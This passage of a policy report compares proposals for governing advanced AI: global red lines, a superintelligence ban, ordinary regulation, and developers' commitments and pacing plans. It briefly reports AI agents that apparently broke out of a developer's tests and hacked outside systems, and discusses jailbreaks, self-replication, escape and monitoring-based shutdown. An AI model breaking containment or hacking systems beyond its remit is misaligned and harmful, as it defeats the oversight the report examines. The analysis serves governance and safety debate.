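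Many dangers could be covered by either a use line or a behaviour line. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that supports the Global Call, uses surveillance as an example. A use line forbids anyone to conduct mass surveillance with an AI system, even though the system may be capable of it. A behaviour line requires the developer to build a system that won't conduct public surveillance, even when a user orders it to or tries a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round its safeguards. Police and courts can enforce the use line after a violation, while the behaviour line depends on engineers and testers getting the system right beforehand.

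### What rivals can agree on

The organisers' main argument is political: they call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Governments that compete over trade and AI still share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who signed both the Beijing statement and the Global Call, compared AI with nuclear power, as many advocates of arms control do. He said rival governments "don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries" (Euronews, 2025).

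Past weapons treaties provide some support for narrower red lines. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, both during the Cold War. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, an international body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

The biological treaty is an awkward example, though. A commenter on *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the organisers' launch post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the treaty had no means of verification and that the Soviet Union massively expanded its secret biological weapons work straight after signing. Some former Soviet biologists later said that their intelligence officers had suspected the Americans of cheating too, because they saw no other point in a treaty that nobody could check. The organisers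 replied that this history was why their text mentions verification and enforcement. The episode barely weakens the claim that rivals can agree on a ban, but it shows that they may not comply with one.

Governments also find it easiest to renounce what they don't want. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that people should stay in control of nuclear weapons, and neither had much reason to want a computer in charge. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because armies have reasons to want them. Surveillance is also harder. In Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, the reporter wondered whether the United States would accept a red line on it, given reports that some American intelligence officials were annoyed with AI companies for refusing to let them use the companies' tools inside the United States. The red lines that all governments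 accept may therefore cover only things that none of them want. Such promises are still worth having, because a later government might find them harder to keep, but they don't show that governments would give up something they do want.

The campaign has offered evidence of its own. By its account, it held six workshops in five countries in the six months after the launch, and the same six risk domains came up independently in every one:

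- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyberattacks
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

Nobody outside the campaign seems to have confirmed this. All six subjects are among the organisers' ten examples, so it's hard to tell how independent the agreement was. The campaign lists participants from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, as well as researchers from American and Asian AI companies. It doesn't list the American or Chinese governments, whose agreement matters most to the argument about rivals.

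### Acts that testers can look for

Advocates also favor red lines because testers can check for a specific act. The post on the OECD's site proposes turning a vague prohibition into a test by having policymakers and experts describe some cases that are definitely acceptable and others that are definitely not, then work through the cases in between until the remaining grey area is negligible.

The post concedes that this works better for some lines than others. It suits self-replication, because copying is an identifiable event with an identifiable result, but not power seeking, since even a persuasive answer to a user's question might count as gaining influence. The post tentatively proposes defining power seeking as any action that leaves the system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That removes the word "unduly", but it would also seem to cover an assistant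 that installs useful software at its user's request.

Some researchers have already tried to write such tests. Shanghai AI Lab, a leading Chinese research institute, published a framework with Concordia AI in July 2025 that sets red lines and earlier warning signs for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, strategic deception and several other dangers. According to Concordia, the accompanying technical report evaluated 18 leading models against them. This is decent evidence that researchers can turn many of the lines into measurements, although rival governments would not yet trust a test just because a laboratory can run it.

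### Lines that already exist

A treaty could build on existing rules and commitments. In 2021, all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a recommendation that calls for a ban on social scoring and mass surveillance by AI, and the EU's AI Act bans social scoring and subliminal manipulation. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported that 27 governments and the EU agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to work out thresholds of unacceptable risk. The body that enforces the chemical weapons ban has begun listing ways people could misuse AI in its field. The largest developers also have safety frameworks in which certain abilities trigger safeguards or a halt.

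Laws and official recommendations, however, mostly cover how AI is used. Limits on what AI systems are capable of, which matter most for the catastrophes that worried the Beijing scientists, exist mainly as company policy. In their launch post, the Global Call's organisers argue that this is a reason for a treaty, because nothing stops a company from setting its thresholds too high or setting none, and careful companies then fall behind careless ones.

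### How developers would show compliance

The IDAIS scientists met in Venice in September 2024 to work out how to enforce the Beijing red lines, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. Their central demand, in the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is that developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that the systems they develop or deploy won't cross red lines such as the Beijing ones.

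The procedure would start with early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A developer would need to do only limited testing on a model below these thresholds, but would have to submit a safety case before deploying one above them. The signatories define a safety case as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. Independent auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check the claims in the safety case. Monitoring would continue after release, and could include automatic checks that shut a model down if somebody ran it in conditions that the safety case didn't cover.

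The signatories would require a safety case before deployment, but they write only that states "could" make developers get independent experts' approval before training a model further. A red line on self-replication may need firmer rules for training than for deployment, since a model that can copy itself might escape before anyone deploys it.

States would also need a way to check on one another. The Venice signatories propose an international body that would first ensure that every member registers its models and prepares for emergencies, and would later help to verify compliance. The Global Call's organisers say any treaty should have three pillars: a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body to oversee implementation. The Chemical Weapons Convention has all three, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has a prohibition but no verification.

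All of this assumes that a developer could make a convincing safety case. According to the post on the OECD's site, the developers of many current language models probably cannot prove that their systems won't cross a given line. Developers can't trace why a model gives a particular output, and they train it to imitate people, who don't reliably behave safely. A low failure rate on ordinary prompts proves little, because attackers search for the rare prompt that makes the model fail.

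According to the post, regulators should set the standard anyway. They already require nuclear plant operators to prove an extremely low probability of failure, even if an operator doesn't yet know how to design a plant that reliable. A developer that can't meet the standard would have to design a different kind of system. As a partial precedent, China requires providers of generative AI to show that their models won't produce prohibited content on sensitive topics, although an occasional failure does far less harm when the subject is politics than when it is how to make a virus.

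How strictly developers must prove compliance may therefore matter more than how many red lines there are. The Beijing signatories would accept "rigorous empirical evaluations" as one way of showing that a system won't cross a line, and most developers could probably keep working under that rule. If regulators demanded near certainty that a model wouldn't cross a line on any input, a treaty whose only red line was help with bioweapons could halt the release of most general-purpose models. Supporters of red lines who promise that innovation can continue are either assuming the looser standard or expecting researchers to find a much better way of building AI.

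### Criticisms of the lists

Gizmodo's reporter complained that the Global Call leaves the details to governments, which is "kinda the hard part". Governments and companies can praise a call like this without giving up anything. The organisers answer that the call was only a first step, and they chose broad wording to build a broad coalition. They considered mentioning extinction but left it out because, they say, it would have stopped most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote instead about losing meaningful human control, which they see as a step towards most of the worst outcomes.

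This is a reasonable defence of the call as a campaign. According to Communications of the ACM, even Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute described it as "a very strong consensus". But the consensus is only that red lines should exist. The Beijing text, which names specific lines, has far fewer signatories.

Critics also complain that many of the examples have no clear point at which a system crosses the line, which makes them look like ordinary regulatory goals. The complaint has some merit, but a line can be useful without marking a natural boundary, as speed limits are. It does need somebody with the authority to choose a number, and the Global Call asks governments to create that authority.

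Other readers thought the red lines on self-replication and termination were too broad. One noted that evolutionary algorithms, which solve problems by copying and varying candidate solutions, involve replication, and that engineers design some control systems never to switch off. Another answered that people can stop almost any current system with a few commands or by cutting the power, and that copying inside a contained program is nothing like spreading across the internet. A carefully drafted treaty could exempt these cases.

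A bigger problem is that the list mixes different kinds of harm. The organisers justify red lines as preventing "the most severe and potentially irreversible harms". An AI that launches nuclear weapons clearly qualifies, but a chatbot that doesn't disclose that it's a chatbot usually does not. Child sexual abuse material is a terrible harm, but the usual remedy is to prosecute the people who make it. The post on the OECD's site itself distinguishes harms that fines or criminal penalties may address from an irreversible loss of control, which they can't deter. Autonomous weapons are different again, because an agreement on them would have to bind armies. Negotiators with such a list might agree on the popular items, announce a success and leave self-replication for later.

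In reply, the organisers can point to signatories such as Beeban Kidron, a British peer who founded a children's rights organisation, and the director general of Reporters Without Borders. Neither seems likely to have joined a campaign only about self-replicating software, and politicians may find child safety easier to defend to voters. The IDAIS scientists have moved towards shorter lists, and their London declaration concentrates on two dangers. According to Tsinghua University, its signatories warn that people with minimal technical skill will gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and that biological misuse will soon follow. Governments could likewise negotiate a separate agreement on each subject, though a campaign for any one of them would attract fewer supporters than the Global Call has.

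Lists also cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. The World Economic Forum (2025), in an article supporting behaviour lines, concedes that they aren't intended to cover every undesirable behaviour. The Beijing scientists promised to add to theirs, but a treaty is much harder to amend than a statement. The Venice safety case would help because the developer must show that the design is safe, which covers more than the items on a list. The termination line is also general, since people could shut down a system that misbehaved in a way nobody had predicted.

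One reader of the launch post asked why superintelligence wasn't on the list, since a system that far surpassed people might find ways around bans on particular acts. The organisers replied that the line on self-improvement would stop precursors to superintelligence. The reader objected that AI companies already use AI to write code and run evaluations, and that a person who approved an AI's research decisions without scrutiny might not slow it down much. The reader suggested measuring how well AI agents do at long real-world tasks, such as running a small business, and forbidding systems above some score. Such a limit could cover dangers nobody had listed. It would also forbid systems that had caused no harm, and governments would have to negotiate over how capable AI may become, a debate that advocates of red lines had hoped to avoid.

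## The case for neither: ordinary regulation and national competition

Some people want neither a ban on superintelligence nor a treaty setting red lines. Most of them would still have each country regulate AI as it regulates other industries, with tests, safety standards and courts.

They hold that position for different reasons. Some think superintelligence is a poor description of where the technology is going. Others expect very powerful AI and fear that a country that stops developing it will give the lead to a rival. Still others fear the institutions that would enforce a limit more than the technology. These arguments don't fit together very well, since someone who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can't easily also argue that whoever builds it first will dominate the world.

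### Is the technology heading for superintelligence?

A veteran of the computer industry made the sceptical case in Persuasion, in reply to Miotti's essay. The writer denies that intelligence is a quantity in which machines could overtake people. Psychologists such as Howard Gardner have described several kinds of intelligence, including linguistic, spatial and musical, and the writer thinks that calling something intelligent is a judgement, like calling it beautiful. Passing the bar exam mostly shows that a chatbot can recall the law, and lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

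The writer is also unimpressed by AI that programs itself. Programmers have used computers to translate their instructions into machine code since the early days of languages such as Fortran, and giving the instructions in plain English is the last step in that development. In the writer's view, such improvement could not keep accelerating, because almost every real process reaches a steady state.

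These points are weaker than the writer thinks. The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because its definition compares AI with people task by task. The point about steady states is probably true, but it gives no reason to expect AI to level off at or below human ability. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, depends on deciding which experiment to run next, and that is different from translating English into code.

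Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a stronger version of this case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change almost everything because firms had to reorganise around it. They expect people to keep control through methods already familiar in industry, such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes. They want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and are wary of trying to keep the technology in a few hands. Their case could hold even if AI keeps getting more capable, but it assumes that ability turns into power only when people give a system the access and authority to act, and that people will be reasonably slow and careful about doing so.

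Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, often appears on the same side. He argues that language models won't reach human-level intelligence because they learn too little about the physical world from text, but he expects machines to surpass people eventually. If he is right, a ban may be premature but would still have a purpose.

The best new evidence against the sceptics concerns self-improvement. METR credits AI with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Del Schlangen, who opposes a ban, reports in the libertarian magazine Reason METR's November 2026 estimate that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. This counts against the view that AI-driven research is just a new way of programming. But the estimate covers one doubling at one company, measured on well-specified tasks, and a runaway process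 would need each speed-up to cause another.

The companies' own warnings are weaker evidence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic warns investors in its leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but lawyers put every risk they can think of into a prospectus.

The Hugging Face attack counts against the claim that product rules are enough. Regulators usually test a product before sale or punish the seller afterwards, but OpenAI's agents broke out while the company was still testing them. A sceptic can answer that ordinary regulation also covers laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. This is a fair answer, but it moves the sceptic some way towards red lines, because the controls on such viruses include an international agreement under which only two laboratories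 in the world keep the smallpox virus.

Supporters of prohibition can accept much of the sceptics' case and still argue, as Mowshowitz does, that a ban on something far off has almost no downside in the meantime. That holds only if the legal definition excludes existing models, and Schlangen argues that the main American bill would cover them.

Supporters of red lines hardly need to argue about superintelligence, because a system far short of it could help somebody make a pathogen. The *Persuasion* writer wants a "clear international statement" that using AI to design deadly viruses is unacceptable, which amounts to a red line. The writer worries that a ban on capable systems would also block the vaccines they might design. That objection applies to the Beijing wording, which covers any system that substantially helps people design biological weapons, whatever its other uses, but not to a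 rule against using AI to make weapons.

The same writer wants independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. If approval has to come before release, this would be a licensing system, which the Trump administration has refused to create.

### The race with rivals

President Trump put the strategic argument simply at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he said that whoever wins in AI wins, that the United States leads China "by a lot", and that he would not "stifle growth". His 2025 order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, printed in the Federal Register, had already described the United States as "in a race for global technology dominance".

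Trump also said he wanted to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A week later he ordered federal agencies to make the change. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that the order gives the new term the legal meaning AI already had. The order also gave the president's science adviser until 28 November to propose a new definition. So when American officials now reject controls on superintelligence, they mean controls on any kind of AI, including red lines.

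The race argument applies even if nobody is reckless. A government may prefer that nobody build superintelligence, but if it stops alone, the danger remains because a rival can still build it. The rival will also get the weapons, medicines and exports that come from having better AI along the way. The government will have given up its lead and, at best, delayed superintelligence.

Supporters of prohibition mostly agree with this. It is one of Miotti's premises, and it is why they want governments to forbid superintelligence everywhere. The race argument is strong against a ban in one country, but against a ban that all the leading countries adopt, it rests only on doubt that the others would keep it.

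How serious that doubt is depends on whether governments believe they could control a superintelligence. If each government thinks it could, each does best by building one whatever the other does, and will be tempted to cheat on any ban. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If each government instead thinks, as Lord Browne does, that no state could control a superintelligence, each would rather stop as long as the other stops, and they mainly need reassurance. Inspections would help in either case, but inspectors would have a much harder job against a government that wanted to cheat. Trump's remarks, including his mockery of warnings that AI could "kill us all", suggest that he thinks winning is possible.

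His claim about the American lead weakens the case against a short pause. If American developers are a year ahead, they could stop for about a year and, at worst, Chinese developers would draw level. The claim doesn't support an indefinite ban, because any lead runs out, and followers may catch up faster than leaders advance.

The race argument is weaker against red lines, since a country loses little by keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. It applies more strongly to a red line on cyberattacks, because an AI that can break into foreign networks is useful in a race as well as dangerous. The standard of proof also matters, because a country that alone demanded near certainty from its developers would fall behind just as it would under a ban.

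The evidence from 2026 bears more on the dangers of racing than on who would win. Basu describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, it supports the claim that competing developers take less care, although it concerns one company and doesn't show that competition was the reason. There is very little evidence on whether a rival would stop too, although the United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI.

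### Who would hold the power

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has raised the political objection at the UN two years in a row. In September 2025 he said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, Axios (2025) reported. In the same speech he called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

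Kratsios repeated the objection at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The White House release *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative to global governance. According to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*, he defined this as a country owning and using the best available technology to benefit its own people, without first trying to build all of it at home.

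By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace, but he had not changed his position. He told the Security Council that a "prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" and that there was no reason to pause development. He did accept that there would be laws. According to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026), he said American representatives would legislate for Americans and urged other countries to do the same for their own people.

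One serious argument against a worldwide ban on superintelligence is that enforcing it would require officials who could find every large cluster of AI chips, learn what its owners were doing with it and make them stop. Those officials could also protect established companies from newcomers, steal secrets or refuse permission for political reasons, and the governments overseeing them would include some that use AI to watch their own citizens. Dean Ball has a related worry about a government-approved superintelligence project. Schlangen makes a similar complaint about the American bill, which would create a new Cabinet department and impose criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

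Prohibitionists reply that superintelligence would be the greatest concentration of power imaginable, whether a company, a state or the system itself held it. They can add that inspectors who enforce a ban on everyone need less power than officials who choose who may build. That second argument holds for a permanent ban but less well for a conditional one, because somebody eventually has to decide whether the conditions are met and which developers may proceed.

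Supporters of red lines have an easier answer. The scheme that the IDAIS scientists drew up in Venice would leave most of the power with national governments, where Kratsios says it belongs. Inspectors have also policed the chemical weapons ban without a world government, although chemical plants matter much less to national power than AI does.

Refusing limits doesn't keep power dispersed either. CSIS notes that the administration wants American AI to be the global benchmark and wants partners to build their "sovereign" systems on American infrastructure. A country that did so would avoid a global regulator but might come to depend on Washington and a few American companies. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the same Security Council meeting that no single actor should dominate AI.

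Secrecy is another problem. On 9 September 2026, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework under which the government reviews frontier models. They objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. That process comes from the executive order Trump signed in June.

### The order and the accord

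In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, Trump wrote that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He also told several agencies to create a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government may help choose.

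This is a capability threshold, so the administration has accepted one of the basic tools of the red-lines campaign. But it covers only cyberattacks, and crossing it leads to an invitation to cooperate, without requiring any developer to halt a model.

Under another clause of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit to develop or release AI models. This stops agencies from reading the section as permission to create a licence, but it doesn't forbid licensing under some other law or prevent Congress from requiring it. News reports sometimes describe the clause too broadly, as ruling out licensing. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, did so when it covered the bill to ban superintelligence.

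Some officials resisted the clause. According to an unnamed source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for this ban on reading the order as creating a licence, while Trump's adviser David Sacks secured the short testing window and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule* describes "a brief flirtation" with licensing before the order came out, and says the result is at odds with the views of most Americans.

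The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported. The one-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

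- internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor settles on one testing method. The signatories did allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks, who had helped keep the June order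 voluntary, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

One commitment comes close to a behaviour red line. Each company promises controls to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". But because the promise covers only "unintended" hacking, a company could still build a model to hack on purpose, and the accord sets no penalty if a model hacks by accident. Under the Venice scheme, an outside expert's doubts would go to a national regulator that could block a release. Under the accord, they go to a committee of the company's board, and the accord gives the government no power to stop the directors from releasing the model anyway.

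Supporters of prohibition see a wider gap. The signatories accept no limit on how capable a model may become, so a company could follow all four steps and still build a superintelligence. The accord would be enough if the sceptics are right about the technology and the companies' checks work, but the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own tests, is a reason to doubt the checks.

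## What AI developers have endorsed, promised and proposed

The White House accord is one of many documents in which AI developers have accepted some limit on their work. Employees signed some of these on their own behalf. Others are companies' promises about their own conduct, which the companies could later rewrite. In September and November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also proposed limits for the whole industry, but these are not yet binding.

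### Who signed what

Several senior people at the largest laboratories signed the Global Call. Global Call for AI Red Lines lists OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic chief information security officer Jason Clinton, and Google DeepMind principal scientist Ian Goodfellow. Peter Norvig, a director of engineering at Google, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, also signed. The campaign's front page lists no chief executive of a large developer.

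Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, signed the call as a company. It is the only big commercial developer of general-purpose models among the organisations that signed, and no American laboratory has followed it. The call leaves governments to choose the red lines, so Z.ai has endorsed negotiating them but hasn't accepted any particular limit on its own models.

No chief executive of a large American laboratory is known to have signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk, so they presumably accept that the danger is serious. They seem to object to the proposed ban, and Amodei has since said so.

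In July 2026 laboratory staff signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports 1,134 signatories at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. They didn't yet ask anyone to slow down, but wanted people to prepare in case that became necessary, as Mowshowitz explains in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He adds that the Hugging Face attack, which became public soon afterwards, left many people far more alarmed. The letter is good evidence that worry about speed is common inside the laboratories, but weaker evidence that the staff would support a slowdown, since someone can want to be able to slow down without wanting to do so now. Some laboratory employees have gone further and backed the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would outlaw superintelligence.

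### Promises to stop

The companies made their most explicit joint promise at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

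At Seoul, AI companies accepted that they might have to stop, but each chooses its own thresholds. Their promise also concerns the risk that remains after safeguards, so a company may build a system with a very dangerous ability as long as it thinks it has the danger under control. A red line would forbid that system whatever the safeguards. The Global Call's organisers are therefore only partly right to cite Seoul as proof that major AI companies "have already acknowledged the need for red lines".

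Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a policy of this kind written before Seoul, has levels modeled on the rules for American laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, explains how the levels worked for biological weapons. A level 2 model might give some instructions, but unreliably and with no more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use such a weapon. Anthropic had to protect a level 3 model better against theft and block its dangerous answers. If it couldn't do so immediately, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

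Anthropic came close to using the rule in February 2025, when its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were releasing models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway, a decision he called painful. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The policy did make a company briefly delay a release under commercial pressure, but nobody outside Anthropic had the power to decide whether the model had passed.

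In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) admitted that such commitments were often vague and poorly justified, but defended them as first drafts. He argued that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, so companies should adopt rough rules early and improve them as problems appear, as they do with their products. He thought critics should ask how often companies revised their rules and whether the companies answered the questions they had left open.

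The weakness of this defence is that a company can also loosen its rules. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Transformer reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that the policy still requires extra safeguards as models reach certain thresholds.

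OpenAI had kept similar flexibility in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. It promised to halt development of any model with "critical" abilities until it had worked out sufficient safeguards, but it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

Both companies made their promises depend on what their rivals do. A promise to stop on those terms is weakest when a race is close, which is when it would matter most. Supporters of a ban and supporters of a treaty can both cite this as evidence that voluntary limits don't last. A company could answer that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful, which may be true but supports a rule that covers everyone.

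### Amodei's case for pacing

Anthropic asked for binding rules before it asked for a slower pace of AI development. It had supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that made developers disclose more about their models. In June 2026 Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moved too slowly.

Anthropic published a framework with that essay. It would require outside testers to examine models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could block a dangerous model or order the developer to withdraw it. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion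 a year on AI research. Those developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell the agency about serious security incidents within 15 days.

By September Amodei thought testing was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

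He had rejected a pause in 2023 because he didn't see what researchers would do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks current models have many of the faults that researchers need to understand. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could, in his view, greatly reduce the risk if developers spent that time on alignment.

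Amodei is careful to say that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Developers would take long enough to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, as some banks do with government supervisors.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
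- The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

Anthropic could act alone only on its own evaluators, and it committed to them immediately. The agreement among companies is legally difficult because antitrust law generally stops competitors from agreeing to hold back. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. He didn't want to wait for legislation, though. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime. He also wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

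Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reported that Altman replied the same day, saying that he agreed and that OpenAI would accept the same kind of evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That is a much smaller concession than slowing research, and it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI hadn't released the agents.

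### Two proposals on 30 November

Amodei and OpenAI both published new proposals on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a possible American law with five parts. They are easiest to follow in the summaries by Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

- Frontier companies would assess a new model's risks when they begin training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents.
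- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- After training a much more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. An agency could extend the wait.
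- The authorities could block training or deployment of models that passed set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei would let a qualified agency set those thresholds, and he gives no values for them. He prefers them to a cap on computing power.

The newest idea is a waiting period that would give people time to study a model before it worked on the next one. Amodei distinguishes using AI as an assistant, which developers already do, from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. He thinks AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

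A 60-day wait would allow at most six generations of models a year, even if AI did all the other work instantly, and a 90-day wait would allow at most four. That would limit the speed of a runaway process, but not how much better each generation is than the last. The wait would also apply only to big improvements, so regulators would have to decide what counts as big, and a company might try to avoid the wait by advancing in many small steps.

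Anthropic has adopted a milder version and now waits 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model to research more capable successors, though it may use the model for safety work right away. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors. Amodei says in his essay that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

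Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It says no incident prompted the delay, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January with its progress on security and alignment. It has moved dozens of technical staff to that work, is moving more than 100 others, and says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI.

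He also said that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) points out that the company had released two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier the same month.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Below them, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Aguirre gives a similar reason in *Control Inversion*.

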